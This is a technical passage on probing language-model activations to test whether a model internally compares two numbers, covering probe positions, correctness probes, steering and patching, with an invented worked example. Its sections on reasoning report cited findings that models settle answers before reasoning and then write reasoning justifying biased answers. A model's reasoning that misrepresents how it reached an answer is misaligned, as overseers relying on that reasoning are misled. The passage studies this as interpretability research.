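In the running example, both numbers start with a 5, so the first generated token shows which number the model names only if 580 is a single token.

All responses to one prompt share the same state at the last prompt token. Suppose the model answers 580 in 80% of its sampled responses and 5.7 × 10^2 in the rest. A probe at that token gives every response the same score, so it cannot separate correct responses from incorrect ones. It also cannot predict the model's answer to this prompt with more than 80% accuracy.

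### Exact answer tokens

The idea of reading the answer itself comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025). According to Wang and colleagues, Orgad's team compared several positions, including the last prompt token, the last generated token and the exact answer, and found that probes for correctness worked best at the exact answer.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, define exact answer tokens as those that carry the information needed to answer the question. If the question asks for the capital of South Carolina and the response begins "It is Columbia, a hub for government", the exact answer is "Columbia". To find it, they gave GPT-4o the question and the response and told it to copy out the short answer, even if that answer was wrong. They allowed up to five attempts per response and dropped the responses where extraction still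 failed. In a manual check, GPT-4o had located the exact answer 96.62% of the time.

Wang and colleagues object that finding the exact answer requires the correct answer as a reference, and often a second model. Luo and colleagues' method doesn't need the correct answer but still needs a second model. Comparison questions usually need neither, because the answer should be one of two numbers in the prompt and a text search can find it.

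The search can still give the wrong result. "5.7 × 10^2 is smaller than 580" mentions both numbers, and the answer to "Which is larger?" is the second. A model may also write 570 or 5.7e2 instead of 5.7 × 10^2, and a search for 580 would match part of 5800. Asking the model to finish with "The answer is" and one of the two numbers prevents most of these errors. The researcher should report how many responses the search could not handle, since those may come from the hardest questions.

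Luo and colleagues tried three positions: the end of the response, the token just before the exact answer, and the last token of the exact answer. They found the patterns they were studying at all three, but did not rank the positions. The token before the answer is useful for comparison questions because its state cannot contain the answer's text.

### What a correctness probe reads at the answer

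A probe at the last answer token could predict correctness by comparing the model's answer with the right one, or by reading a cue in the answer alone. Luo and colleagues' experiments help separate these possibilities. They blocked attention to the key words of the question and sorted responses by whether the probe's prediction changed. They then ran the responses through the model without the question. Predictions shifted substantially for the responses that blocking had affected but hardly moved for the others, so for those others the probe must have been using information in the response itself.

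For factual questions, a probe could legitimately judge correctness from the answer alone, since "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina" can be true or false without the question. But in a comparison question, "580" is neither right nor wrong until the reader knows the other number and the relation being asked about. If a correctness probe for comparison questions keeps its score after the researcher removes the question, it is using a shortcut.

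Such a shortcut can exist even in a crossed set. Suppose a model names the number in ordinary notation whenever it is the right answer, and also in 60% of the other cases. Out of 100 questions, it gives 80 answers in ordinary notation, 50 of them right, and 20 in scientific notation, all right. A probe that reads only the answer's notation then predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.64.

A stricter test uses equal numbers of all four combinations of the option the model names and the option it should name. Let c be +1 if the model names the first option and −1 if it names the second, and let q be the same for the required option. The answer is right when c and q match. As with order and relation, a linear probe for whether the answer is right cannot classify all four combinations correctly if the state holds c and q only along separate directions. A perfect linear probe is therefore evidence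 that the model has combined its printed answer with information about the right one. The probe could still be detecting a judgement about text the model has just read, rather than a trace of how it chose the answer.

### The end of the first sentence

Wang and colleagues propose reading the last token of the response's first sentence, because a model's answer often comes early and is followed by less relevant text. They scan the response from left to right and end the sentence at the first full stop that is not part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or a person's initials. Without the exception for decimals, the rule would cut "5.7 × 10^2" in the running example after the 5.

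They trained small neural networks to predict whether answers were hallucinations, using five question-answering datasets. They used the same automatic rule to choose the layer at both positions. The table gives the AUROC for two instruction-tuned models.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, last generated token | Llama-3.1-8B, end of first sentence | Mistral-7B, last generated token | Mistral-7B, end of first sentence |
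|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.671 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| SQuAD | 0.638 | 0.890 | 0.868 | 0.877 |
| HotpotQA | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.881 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.786 | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The average gain was 0.150 for Llama but 0.016 for Mistral. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models' responses end. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, whereas Llama often continued until it reached the 30-token limit, so its last token often fell at an arbitrary point in a later sentence. The results are strong evidence against reading the last token of a response cut off by a length limit, but weaker evidence against reading the last token of a response that finished naturally.

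HotpotQA includes some comparison questions, and one of Wang and colleagues' examples asks whether two film directors had the same nationality. Llama began with "No", then wrote that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes. A probe at the end of the first sentence therefore follows a different answer from a probe at the end of the response. A researcher who labels correctness must label the answer that activations at the probed token can reflect.

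When a model answers a comparison question immediately in free text, the end of its first sentence is a reasonable place to read activations. This position approximates where the answer appears, so it has little advantage if the researcher can find the exact answer with a text search. If the model reasons before it answers, the first sentence may not contain the answer, as in "Let me convert both numbers".

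### Input tokens and output tokens

A state at the answer carries more information about what the model printed than a state in the question does. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with yes-or-no judgements. In one task, the model judged whether texts such as "Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's child." make sense. At each layer, the researchers averaged the states of the judged text into one vector and the states of the generated answer into another, then trained linear probes on each to predict the correct judgement.

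They then checked whether higher probe accuracy went with more accurate printed answers across models, tasks and prompt formats. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.62 for the output tokens and −0.15 for the input tokens. Changing the prompt format moved probe accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points at the output tokens and 0.7 at the input tokens.

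This result is partly expected, because the state at a printed "yes" can contain the word "yes", and a probe that read only that word would be right exactly as often as the model. The correlation therefore does not show that output tokens hold better information about the question.

Waldis and colleagues also stopped all later tokens from attending to the instruction. The share of correct printed answers fell by 58 percentage points, while probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the input tokens and 3.0 at the output tokens. The models had been right about 66% of the time, so their accuracy fell to about 8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Most outputs must have stopped being a plain "yes" or "no", which makes sense because the models could not read the instruction to answer that way. Probes could still read the information needed for the judgement after the printed answers had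 stopped being useful.

Activations on the question tokens are therefore better for testing what the model has computed about a comparison, while the answer tokens are more useful for testing how it then uses the result.

### Averaging over generated tokens

Averaging over the response avoids having to choose a token. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (ICML 2026) found that the average state over generated tokens aligned better with reference embeddings (vectors from outside the model that represent the same items) than any single token's state did. The result held for vision-language, reasoning and protein-language tasks. Mixing states from different parts of a response or from different sampled responses also improved alignment. Averaging prompt tokens did not bring the same benefit.

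Alignment measures whether items that are close together in one set of vectors are also close together in the other, which is different from measuring correctness. "580 is larger" and "570 is larger" have almost the same wording and topic, so a good general-purpose embedding might place them close together, although only one answers the running example correctly. If the reference vectors varied equally along 100 independent directions, one of which was correctness, an average that lost only that direction would keep 99% of the variation, but a correctness probe on it would have an AUROC of 0.5.

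Averaging over the whole response also gives most of the weight to its longest part. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then a three-token answer, the answer receives about 1.5% of the weight. Averaging only the last four tokens gives the answer more weight if the response ends there, but misses it if the model adds another sentence. The two averages can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same responses. The window is more consistent when it is defined by the position of the exact answer rather than by the end of the response.

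### Before the reasoning starts

A model that reasons in writing may favour an answer before it writes its first word. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they read the model's state at the colon. Their probe used the difference between the average state for prompts that led to a final "yes" and the average for prompts that led to a final "no". They randomised which answer was option A, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

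The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms, at least 0.993 on social norms, and 0.808 to 0.961 on sports. Their AUROC was lower on logical deduction, at 0.688 to 0.878. Written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models often work out those answers during the reasoning.

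This explanation fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models, as the results for logical deduction show.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |
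| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, even though its answers were already the most predictable before it reasoned. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the least predictable. One possible reason is that Cox and colleagues sampled the responses with some randomness. If a weak model is close to guessing, its final answer depends partly on chance, which can't be predicted from any earlier state.

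A probe may also predict a final answer that the model would not give immediately. On anachronisms, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 1.000, yet reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%. Unless many of the direct answers failed because of their format, the probe must have used the state before the reasoning to predict some correct answers that the model did not give when asked to answer at once. The two conditions used different prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it resembles the gap that Yuchi and colleagues found between the order that could be read from the activations and the model's stated answers.

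Later reasoning can also override an early preference. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake implying the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronisms task changed in every model.

### During the reasoning

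Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to follow an answer as it develops. They cut each training response at random points so that the probes learned to predict the model's final choice from reasoning of any length. They compared the probes with two other methods. Forced answering stops the reasoning and makes the model choose an option immediately. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial reasoning and reports which answer the model appears to have chosen, if any.

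On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probes and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning. The monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

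They trained the probes only on the easy questions, so poor transfer could explain some of the low early scores on the hard ones. But forced answering needs no training and showed the same gradual rise, which supports their interpretation that the models were still working out the answer.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, using the same easy questions. Averaged over the response, probe accuracy was 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 88.0% for the full model. Comparing 5.7 × 10^2 with 580 could likewise be easy for one model and require written steps from another.

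The linear probe in the same study was right only 31.9% of the time, but it had to work at any point in the reasoning. Cox and colleagues' linear probes read one fixed position and did much better, although on different models and tasks. For comparison questions, it makes sense to use linear probes at fixed landmarks and an attention probe only for the text between them.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%, about chance. They take this as evidence that the probe reads the answer rather than solving the question. But random labels follow no rule, so even a probe that could solve the questions would fail to predict the labels of new ones. The control rules out some forms of leakage, but it doesn't rule out that the probe computes the answer itself.

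The probes predict the model's own final choice, which may be wrong, and an early prediction may change. In one example, the model was asked for the output of a Python 3 command. The probe's confidence in a wrong answer, based on Python 2, rose to 90%, then shifted when the model's reasoning identified the difference between the two versions.

The model's written reasoning can also make the comparison easier. Asked to compare 5.7 × 10^2 with 580, the model may write "5.7 × 10^2 is 570", after which it only has to compare two numbers in the same notation. If a probe can read the order only after this conversion, the result shows that the model can compare the rewritten numbers, not that it had compared the originals while reading the question.

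### Reversed questions

A model's early answer may also reflect a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, examined pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". According to Cox and colleagues' summary, models were systematically biased on such questions and then justified the biased answers in their written reasoning. If X and Y differ in size, a model that answers "yes" to both questions has got one wrong, even if both explanations are convincing.

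Such contradictions could be very common when a biased model answers directly. If Gemma-2-2B-IT kept the "Yes" bias that Singhvi found on decimals of equal length, it would contradict itself on about 95% of reversed pairs.

A probe can predict biased answers perfectly. Suppose a model is asked about each pair of numbers in both orders. It compares the numbers correctly in half of the pairs but always names the second option in the other half. It then answers 75% of questions correctly and contradicts itself on half of the pairs. A probe that predicts the model's eventual answer before the reasoning could still score 100%, even though the model made no comparison in half of the pairs.

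A model can answer consistently without comparing the two values. For example, a model that ignores the exponent picks 580 as the larger number in both orders, which is right against 5.7 × 10^2 but wrong against 5.9 × 10^2. Reversing the question reveals biases towards a position or towards "yes", but the test set also needs pairs on which surface cues give the wrong answer.

### A procedure for comparison questions

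To test a model that reasons in writing, a researcher would:

1. Take the crossed set, which contains both orders of every pair, and ask the model to end each response with "The answer is" and one of the two numbers.
2. Generate the responses by always taking the most likely next token, and save the tokens. If the responses are sampled instead, keep all those for one pair in the same part of the data.
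3. Mark the last prompt token, the end of each reasoning sentence, the end of the reasoning, the token before the answer and the last token of the answer.
4. At each fixed position, train one linear probe for the order label and another for the option the model eventually names. Within the reasoning, score sentences before and after any conversion separately.
5. At the end of each sentence, check whether the text already states the answer, and use forced answering to find out what the model would say at that point.
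6. Score the two orders of each pair together, counting the pair as right only if both predictions are right. Random guessing then scores 25%, and always choosing the second option scores 0%.

The researcher can then group the pairs by the model's final answers and compare those answers with the order probe's output at the last prompt token. The table applies to questions that ask for the larger number.

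| Final answers in the two orders | Order probe before the reasoning succeeds | Order probe before the reasoning is near chance |
|---|---|---|
| The right number both times | The order was readable before the reasoning, and the answers agree with it | The reasoning may have produced the comparison, or the order was not linearly readable earlier |
| The same position both times | The order was readable, but the answers followed a position bias | The answers followed a position bias, and there is no evidence of a comparison |
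| The wrong number both times | The order was readable, but the model answered on another basis | A surface cue, such as the larger numeral, may explain the answers |

The pairs in the middle row best separate the order from the model's answer, because the model names the same position both times while the order label reverses. A probe that reads only the model's choice therefore scores exactly 50% on the order of these pairs, so a clearly higher score on new pairs of this kind must come from something else in the state.

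## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

An order probe may correctly predict that 580 is larger in the running example while the model prints 5.7 × 10^2. Yuchi and colleagues found many such disagreements. At least four explanations fit, so a disagreement doesn't by itself show that the model computed the correct answer but failed to give it.

| Explanation | What happened | How to test it |
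|---|---|---|
| The model lost the order | The model compared the numbers, but later layers erased or outweighed the result | Track the model's preference between the two answers from layer to layer, and remove parts of the last layers |
| The model did not use the order | The state contains the order, but the answer depends on something else, such as position | Patch in a different order and check whether the answer follows |
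| The probe made the comparison | The state contains both sizes, and the probe subtracts them | Train the same probe on states that cannot reflect a comparison |
| The probe is unreliable | The state does not contain the order for this question, and the probe guessed or used a surface cue | Train several probes on different data and check whether they agree |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, gives similar reasons for not treating a high probe score as evidence that the model uses what the probe finds.

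### Checking the probe with split halves

The easiest test is of the probe itself. The researcher splits the training pairs in half, trains a probe on each half, and applies both probes to the same test questions. If a state clearly encodes the order, both probes should find it. Otherwise, their predictions depend on chance features of the training data, and they will agree only about half the time. A probe's confidence can't replace this check, because it measures the state's distance from the probe's boundary, and a state can lie far from the boundary for reasons unrelated to the order.

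The same two probes, A and B, can help explain errors. The researcher takes the test questions that A gets wrong and counts how many B also gets wrong.

| Share of A's errors that B repeats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Close to 100% | The states point to the wrong order, or both probes learned the same shortcut |
| About 50% | The order is not linearly readable in those states |
| Well below 50% | The order is readable, but A missed it because of its training sample |

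The errors should come from one of the probes trained on half the data. A probe trained on all the data shares training examples with both A and B, so A and B would tend to repeat its mistakes.

Disagreement is a sign of probe error, but agreement does not prove that the model represents the order. Two probes that learned to favour the larger numeral would wrongly agree that 5.9 × 10^2 is smaller than 580. The text-only baseline and control tasks help detect such shortcuts. Agreement between two probes on a single question is also weak evidence, because they would agree half the time by chance. Repeating the split ten times gives 20 probes, but they are not independent because their training sets overlap.

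### Checking who made the comparison

Half-trained probes can agree perfectly even if they are subtracting the numbers themselves. In the model that Hindupur and colleagues studied, a linear probe could read the order of the two numbers before the neurons that compare them had acted. The separate-prompt control is the most direct test of whether a probe is doing the subtraction, because it measures how well the probe does when the model could not have compared the numbers.

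Plotting the probe's score against the log-ratio can also help show whether the model or the probe makes the comparison. If the probe computes f(a) − f(b), its score should be close to zero for 570 and 580 and far from zero for 570 and 5800. If it reads the result of a comparison the model has already made, such as the two-valued signal that Hindupur and colleagues found after layer 15, the scores for the two pairs should be similar. A sharp jump at a log-ratio of zero suggests that the model made the comparison. A gradual slope is harder to interpret, because a model might also represent how much larger one number is.

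### Losing the order in the last layers

In *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, Singhvi avoided this problem by using a direction that needs no training. Gemma-2-2B-IT scores each possible next token by multiplying the final state by a fixed vector for that token. Singhvi applied the difference between the vectors for "Yes" and "No" to the state after every layer:

gap = h·(u_Yes − u_No) / ‖u_Yes − u_No‖

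A positive gap favours "Yes". The model's own weights determine this direction, so it cannot have learned from the researcher's labels to subtract the numbers.

The model's layers run from 0 to 25. The gap's accuracy stayed near chance until around layer 23, where it peaked. Singhvi reports 80% to 90% accuracy in the late layers. By layer 25, accuracy on decimals had fallen back close to chance.

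To find the cause, Singhvi replaced parts of layer 25 with the corresponding parts of layer 24 from the same run. Accuracy improved considerably when he replaced the output of the feed-forward step or the whole state after the layer. Other replacements often lowered accuracy. He then ranked the 9,216 neurons in the last feed-forward step by how strongly they pushed towards the wrong answer. Switching off the worst 50 improved accuracy, and switching off about 10 gave a smaller gain. The results were similar when he chose the neurons using one set of questions and measured accuracy on another.

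Many of the most harmful neurons seem to be the same across different kinds of number. Singhvi listed the 30 most harmful neurons for each of four kinds of number pair, and 17 to 27 of the neurons on each list were also among the 50 most harmful overall.

However, the last layers may have shifted the gaps towards "Yes" without erasing their order. Suppose the gap after layer 23 is +1 when the answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No", and later layers add 2 to every gap. The gaps become +3 and +1, so the model always answers "Yes" and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. But the "Yes" questions still have higher gaps, so the AUROC is still 1. Such a shift would fit the model's strong bias towards "Yes" on decimals, and Singhvi found that the average gap moved towards "Yes" in the last two layers. Comparing the AUROC after layers 23 and 25 would show whether the model lost the order or only shifted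 the gaps.

The patching result is also ambiguous, because replacing layer 25's feed-forward output with layer 24's removes layer 25's contribution but adds layer 24's a second time. Setting the layer-25 output to its average value would be a cleaner test, and switching off 50 random neurons would show how much of the gain depends on which neurons the researcher chooses. The study is a short project on one small model. Because "Yes" always means that a is larger, the gap could reflect either the order of the numbers or the required answer.

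### Information that is present but unused

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a task without comparisons. The prompts assign a word to a label, as in "KEY1 = [apple]", then assign another word to a second label, with hundreds of filler tokens after each. The model must then recall the word for KEY1. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B often named a wrong word. On those trials, a probe on the final layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. A probe on a middle layer recovered it only 8% of the time.

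Patching showed that late attention layers restored the right word, while late feed-forward steps worked against it, as in Singhvi's study. Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400 in a version with 1,024 filler tokens. This shows that the model can name the word when it has appeared recently. It is weaker evidence that the model had retained the word without using it, because the repetition supplies the information again. The probe's accuracy had already fallen to 39% with 512 filler tokens.

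Karim and colleagues also give a formal test for unused information. Let V be the right answer, H the state, Y the model's answer and f(H) the probe's prediction. Then

I(V; H) − I(V; Y) ≥ I(V; f(H)) − I(V; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the right-hand side is positive, the state contains information that the answer does not. For two equally common answers, a probe with error rate ε carries at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) = −ε log2(ε) − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε).

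The probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B made errors on 1.6% of pairs, so its output carried at least 0.88 of the 1 bit needed to determine the order. The model nearly always named the second number, so its answers carried almost no information about the order. But a state that holds both sizes contains all the information about their order, even if the model never compares them. The inequality therefore shows a gap between the information in the model's state and in its answers, but not which of the four explanations is right.

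### Training the answer as well as the probe

The comparison also favoured the probes. Yuchi and colleagues trained each probe on 8,000 labelled questions, but gave the model only one worked example before asking for its answer. The probes averaged 96.4% and the stated answers 57.3%. To make the training more equal, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 questions using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Average stated accuracy rose to 91.6%, which reduced the gap from 39 points to about 5. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better than its original probe, at 96.4% compared with 94.8%.

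Most of the original gap therefore reflects a lack of training on the task. But fine-tuning can change how the model represents and compares numbers as well as how it reports the result, so the comparison with the probe is still not completely fair. A researcher could train only the layers after the one the probe reads. If stated accuracy then reached the probe's level, the earlier states must already have contained enough information. The trained layers might still be comparing the numbers themselves, as a probe can.

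In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model and the order probe together:

L_total = L_answer + β L_probe

L_answer is the usual loss for predicting the answer text, and L_probe is the probe's logistic loss. They set β to 0.02 and attached the probe 90% of the way through the layers. The probe's loss can also change earlier layers, because training passes the error signal back through them. The table gives stated accuracy after each kind of fine-tuning.

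| Model | Without probe loss | With probe loss | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.69% | 89.69% | +3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.06% | 95.19% | +11.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.44% | 94.56% | +0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.44% | 95.81% | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.69% | 99.31% | +3.62 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.75% | 90.25% | +2.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.19% | 99.00% | +2.81 |
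| Average | 91.61% | 94.83% | +3.22 |

One model accounts for about half of the total gain, and without it the average gain is 1.9 points. On a test set of 1,600 questions, Llama-2-7B's score changes by only two questions and Llama-3.1's falls by ten, and both differences are too small to mean much. The settings search covered 13 non-zero values of β and ten probe depths, which gave the version with the probe loss more chances to do well.

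Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. Their experiment shows that adding a probe loss during fine-tuning improved the answers in most of the models, but not that the models answer by using the order that the probe reads. Every question asks for the larger number, so the order label also gives the right option, and the probe loss might help simply by training the answer a second time, at an earlier layer. Asking for both the larger and the smaller number of each pair, in separate questions, would distinguish these explanations. Patching the order in the fine-tuned model would test whether its answers depend on it. A probe loss for the numbers' sizes did not help, perhaps because the models already encoded the sizes accurately.

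### Why pushing along a probe's direction can fail

A more direct test of use is to push the state along the probe's direction while the model runs. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still be using the order. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept often has little effect on behaviour.

They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using a range of directions:

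w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference between the two classes, and Σ describes how states vary within a class. When λ is small, the direction gives little weight to features that vary for unrelated reasons. When λ is very large, the direction points the same way as Δμ. To make the comparison fair, the strength of each push was adjusted so that it had the same side effect on the model's predictions for unrelated sentences.

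| | Best probe direction | Mean difference, Δμ |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC when used as a probe | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Effect of a push on truthfulness, relative to Δμ | 21–64% | 100% |
| Effect of a push on sentiment, relative to Δμ | 99–111% | 100% |

In 59 of 60 cases across ten layers in each model, the best directions for pushing were at least as close to Δμ as the best directions for probing were. The result for sentiment depended largely on the texts. When the researchers used the same texts for probing and pushing, a direction close to the best sentiment probe had 34% of the effect of Δμ in Qwen and 54% in Gemma. Truthfulness in Gemma was an exception. A direction close to the best probe had 130% of the effect of Δμ there, but removing an instruction from the prompt had made Δμ itself much less effective.

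A small example shows why a good probe can be a poor direction to push. Let o be the order, either +1 or −1, and let n be variation due to notation, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one coordinate of the state holds o + 3n and another holds n. A probe with weights (1, −3) recovers o exactly:

(o + 3n) − 3n = o

Suppose the model reads the order from the first coordinate. A push of length one along the probe's direction moves that coordinate by only 1/√10, or about 0.32, because most of the push goes into the notation coordinate. The mean difference, Δμ, lies entirely along the first coordinate, so a push of length one along Δμ moves that coordinate by 1. But as a probe, Δμ has an AUROC of only 0.68, because notation adds so much noise.

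Sadeghi and Becker found a similar geometry. The cosine between a near-optimal probe direction and Δμ was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. They did not study comparison questions, and they measured changes in the model's preferences rather than in its answers. Still, a failed push along an order probe's direction is weak evidence that the model does not use the order. It makes sense to also try the mean difference and compare both with random directions that have the same side effect.

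### Patching a located subspace

Distributed alignment search is better suited to this test, because it chooses directions by their effect on the answer and patches in values that the model produced in another run. Hindupur and colleagues changed most answers by patching the two-dimensional plane that holds both sizes. They also set the plane's coordinates to typical values for pairs of numbers on a 9 × 9 grid, and the model's answer switched along a line nearly parallel to the boundary between the two orders. This is more systematic evidence that the model uses the plane than the effect of a single push.

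High probe accuracy is a poor guide to where to patch. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, while the effect of interventions was localised and centred at layer 5. A researcher therefore has to test several layers and tokens. A null result is more convincing if the same procedure succeeds elsewhere in the model.

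Wrong answers also need a different patch from right ones. In the running example, the probe finds that b is larger, but the model names a. Patching in the opposite order would predict the answer a, which the model already gives, so the test could not reveal anything. Two other patches are more informative:

- On questions the model answers correctly, patch in the opposite order. If the answers switch, the model can use this part of the state.
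- On questions it answers wrongly, patch in the same order from a question it answered correctly. If the answers become right, the original signal was too weak or distorted for the model to use, even though the probe could read it. If they stay wrong, something else probably determines the answer.

For the running example, the saved state could come from "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 900?", provided the model answers it correctly.

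### Correctness and the model's own judgement

Another possibility is that a probe trained on correctness labels is reading the model's judgement of its answer rather than the answer's correctness, since models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on cases where the model misjudged its answer.

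Lu asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to solve maths problems and answer questions about film actors. After each answer, Lu used a separate prompt to ask the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept only clear judgements, where the probability of "Yes" was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Lu read the activations at the last token of the answer, before the model received the request for a judgement.

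Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the model's judgements. Lu fitted this direction on one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. The AUROCs should have been below 0.5 if the direction had detected correctness.

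A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the state contains correctness with strength α and self-judgement with strength β, each along a direction of length one. A researcher takes the average state for right, endorsed answers and subtracts the average for wrong, rejected ones. Along that direction, wrong but endorsed answers score higher than right but rejected ones by

4(β² − α²)

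The direction therefore follows the model's judgement whenever β is larger than α.

Lu's sample contains only confident judgements on questions that the model gets right only some of the time, so it does not show how common such conflicts are. The directions were also differences between averages. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, such directions were much worse probes than directions adjusted for unrelated variation. A trained probe might follow correctness more closely.

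An order label avoids the problem because it does not depend on the model's answer. A researcher who uses correctness labels for comparison questions should include wrong answers that the model accepts and right answers that it rejects in the test, and score these separately from the rest.

### A procedure for the running example

All the results in this example are invented. The test set has 100 close pairs, including 570 and 580, each in all 16 versions, for a total of 1,600 prompts. The model has 28 layers. The options are labelled A and B, so the researcher can read the choice from a single token. The model chooses 5.7 × 10^2.

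1. Collect the answers and states from the same prompts. The model answers 960 questions correctly and 640 wrongly. An order probe at the question mark is right on 576 of those 640, or 90%, so there is a gap to explain.
2. Split the training pairs in half ten times and train 20 probes. In the running example, 19 of them predict that 580 is larger. A text-only baseline scores 58% on the test set, so neither guessing nor simple surface cues are likely to explain the probe's success.
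3. Train a probe on states from separate prompts. It scores 70%, compared with 90% for the probe at the question mark. Subtracting separately encoded sizes therefore does not seem to account for the whole result.
4. At the last token, measure the model's preference between the two letters after each layer, and compare it with the required option. The AUROC is 0.91 after layer 24 but 0.64 after layer 28. The right option had reached the model's preference, and the last four layers lost much of it.
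5. Find the order's subspace on training pairs, then patch in the opposite order on test pairs. This reverses the preference after layer 24 in 82% of questions, but changes the final answer in only 18%. A random subspace changes 3%. The preference after layer 24 therefore depends on the order, but the final answer mostly does not.
6. Replace the feed-forward output of each of the last four layers with its average, one layer at a time. Choose the layer on validation pairs and test it on new ones. Replacing the output of layer 27 raises accuracy from 60% to 83% and changes the running example's answer to 580. Patching in the opposite order now changes 79% of final answers.

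These results would suggest that the model made the comparison and then lost it in layer 27. If the AUROC in the fourth step had stayed at 0.91 while accuracy was only 60%, the likely cause would have been a bias towards one letter, which a different cut-off could correct. If the AUROC had been 0.64 or lower at every layer, the order would probably never have had much influence on the answer.
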